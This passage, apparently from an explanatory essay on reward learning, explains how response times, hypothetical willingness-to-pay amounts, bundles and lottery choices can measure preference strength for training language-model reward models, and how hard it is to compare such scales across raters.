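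Speed may also reflect how obvious a difference is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments in which participants judged which of two numbers was larger. Participants answered faster when the question was easier, although they presumably did not care about either number. A rater can spot the typo "goverment" at a glance but may need to look up a dose to recognise that advice is lethal, so response times could make the typo look like the more serious flaw.

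### Prices and bundles

Asking people what they would give up for the better response can show how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from binary choices alone. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. The labels are the same whichever improvement matters more, so any rule for choosing between the models based only on the labels will sometimes be wrong.

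Instead, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and the labelers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary label. If w is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

(r(y) − r(y′) − w)².

If everyone would pay 5 cents to fix the typo and 5 dollars to avoid the lethal advice, the reward gaps are 0.05 and 5, even though all the choices are unanimous. This measures the gaps in dollars instead of units of choice noise, and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. The payments were hypothetical, so people may have named amounts they would not actually pay.

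Whitfill and Slocum then trained Mistral-7B on these amounts and compared it with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the two models gave the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The model trained on amounts did better when pairs were weighted by willingness to pay (56.7% against 52.8%), and also when another language model judged the importance of each pair. It did worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Training on amounts thus seems to have put less weight on style and more on substance.

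Bundles allow similar trade-offs without money. In the earlier example of answers about a medicine, 90% of people preferred an added warning, a gap of 2.20. A developer could ask raters to compare the misspelt answer with the warning and the correctly spelt answer without it. If 88% chose the misspelt answer, the typo would lower the reward by 2.20 − 1.99, or about 0.2, rather than the 3.9 in the earlier example. The gap is still measured in units of noise, but the noise now comes from a comparison in which raters have to give up either the warning or the correct spelling.

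### Lotteries

A lottery can measure a unanimous preference even if people never make mistakes. Let y be the correct answer, y′ the dangerous one and z the misspelt one. Everyone prefers y to z and z to y′. A rater now chooses between getting z for certain and a lottery that gives y with probability q and y′ otherwise. If the rater is indifferent and cares only about expected utility, then

u(z) = q · u(y) + (1 − q) · u(y′),

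which rearranges to

u(y) − u(z) = (1 − q) · (u(y) − u(y′)).

For a rater who is indifferent at q = 0.999, the dangerous answer is a thousand times as bad as the misspelt one. Even unanimous answers now give upper and lower limits on this ratio. If all ten raters prefer the misspelt answer at q = 0.99 and all ten prefer the lottery at q = 0.9999, the ratio is between 100 and 10,000 for each of them.

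*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general result that choices between lotteries over sequences of actions determine each sequence's total reward up to a constant and a positive multiple. The reward difference between two chosen outcomes can then serve as the unit. To use the ratios in training, a developer still has to set the overall scale against β. For example, if the typo has a reward gap of 0.05, the dangerous answer gets a gap of 50.

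To fit a reward model, one can replace the reward of a single response in the Bradley–Terry formula with the lottery's expected reward, qr(y) + (1 − q)r(y′). The known probabilities would still determine the ratios between reward gaps even if the choices contained some random error.

A drawback of lotteries is that the answers also reflect people's attitudes to risk. A cautious rater may demand q = 0.9999 where a bolder one accepts 0.99, though both dislike the dangerous answer equally. This is less of a problem for training, because a language model that samples its answers is itself a lottery, and its developer has to decide how much risk of a bad answer is acceptable. A rater might also refuse to accept any chance of lethal advice, however small, in exchange for avoiding a typo. The ratio would then be infinite because of what the rater values, not because the sample happened to contain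 no dissent.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest future work on ratings inferred from lottery choices. People may find it hard to think about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad answer, so a developer would have to check that their choices are consistent before inferring ratings from them.

### Comparing one person's unit with another's

All these methods can say something about the strength of one person's preferences, but averaging across people requires a further assumption.

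| Data | Unit for one person | Assumption needed to compare people |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ratings | one grade | everyone uses the grades in the same way |
| Response times | the decision threshold | everyone has the same threshold |
| Willingness to pay | one dollar | a dollar is worth the same to everyone |
| Lotteries | the difference between two fixed outcomes | everyone cares equally about that difference |

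*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average utility difference in a group of anonymous raters, even if each rater makes only one choice. The method uses each response time to estimate the strength of that choice, then averages the estimates. The raters may have different preferences, but they must all share one threshold, which the method can estimate from the recorded times. If thresholds differed, a hasty rater with a low threshold would seem to have a stronger preference than a careful one. Echenique and colleagues compare the shared threshold to assuming the same amount of noise for everyone in the Bradley–Terry model.

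Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's stated amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that someone who names large sums does not dominate. This treats all labelers as having equally strong preferences overall. That may be a fair rule, but the amounts cannot show that the labelers' preferences are equally strong. Choices between lotteries cannot show this either, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person.
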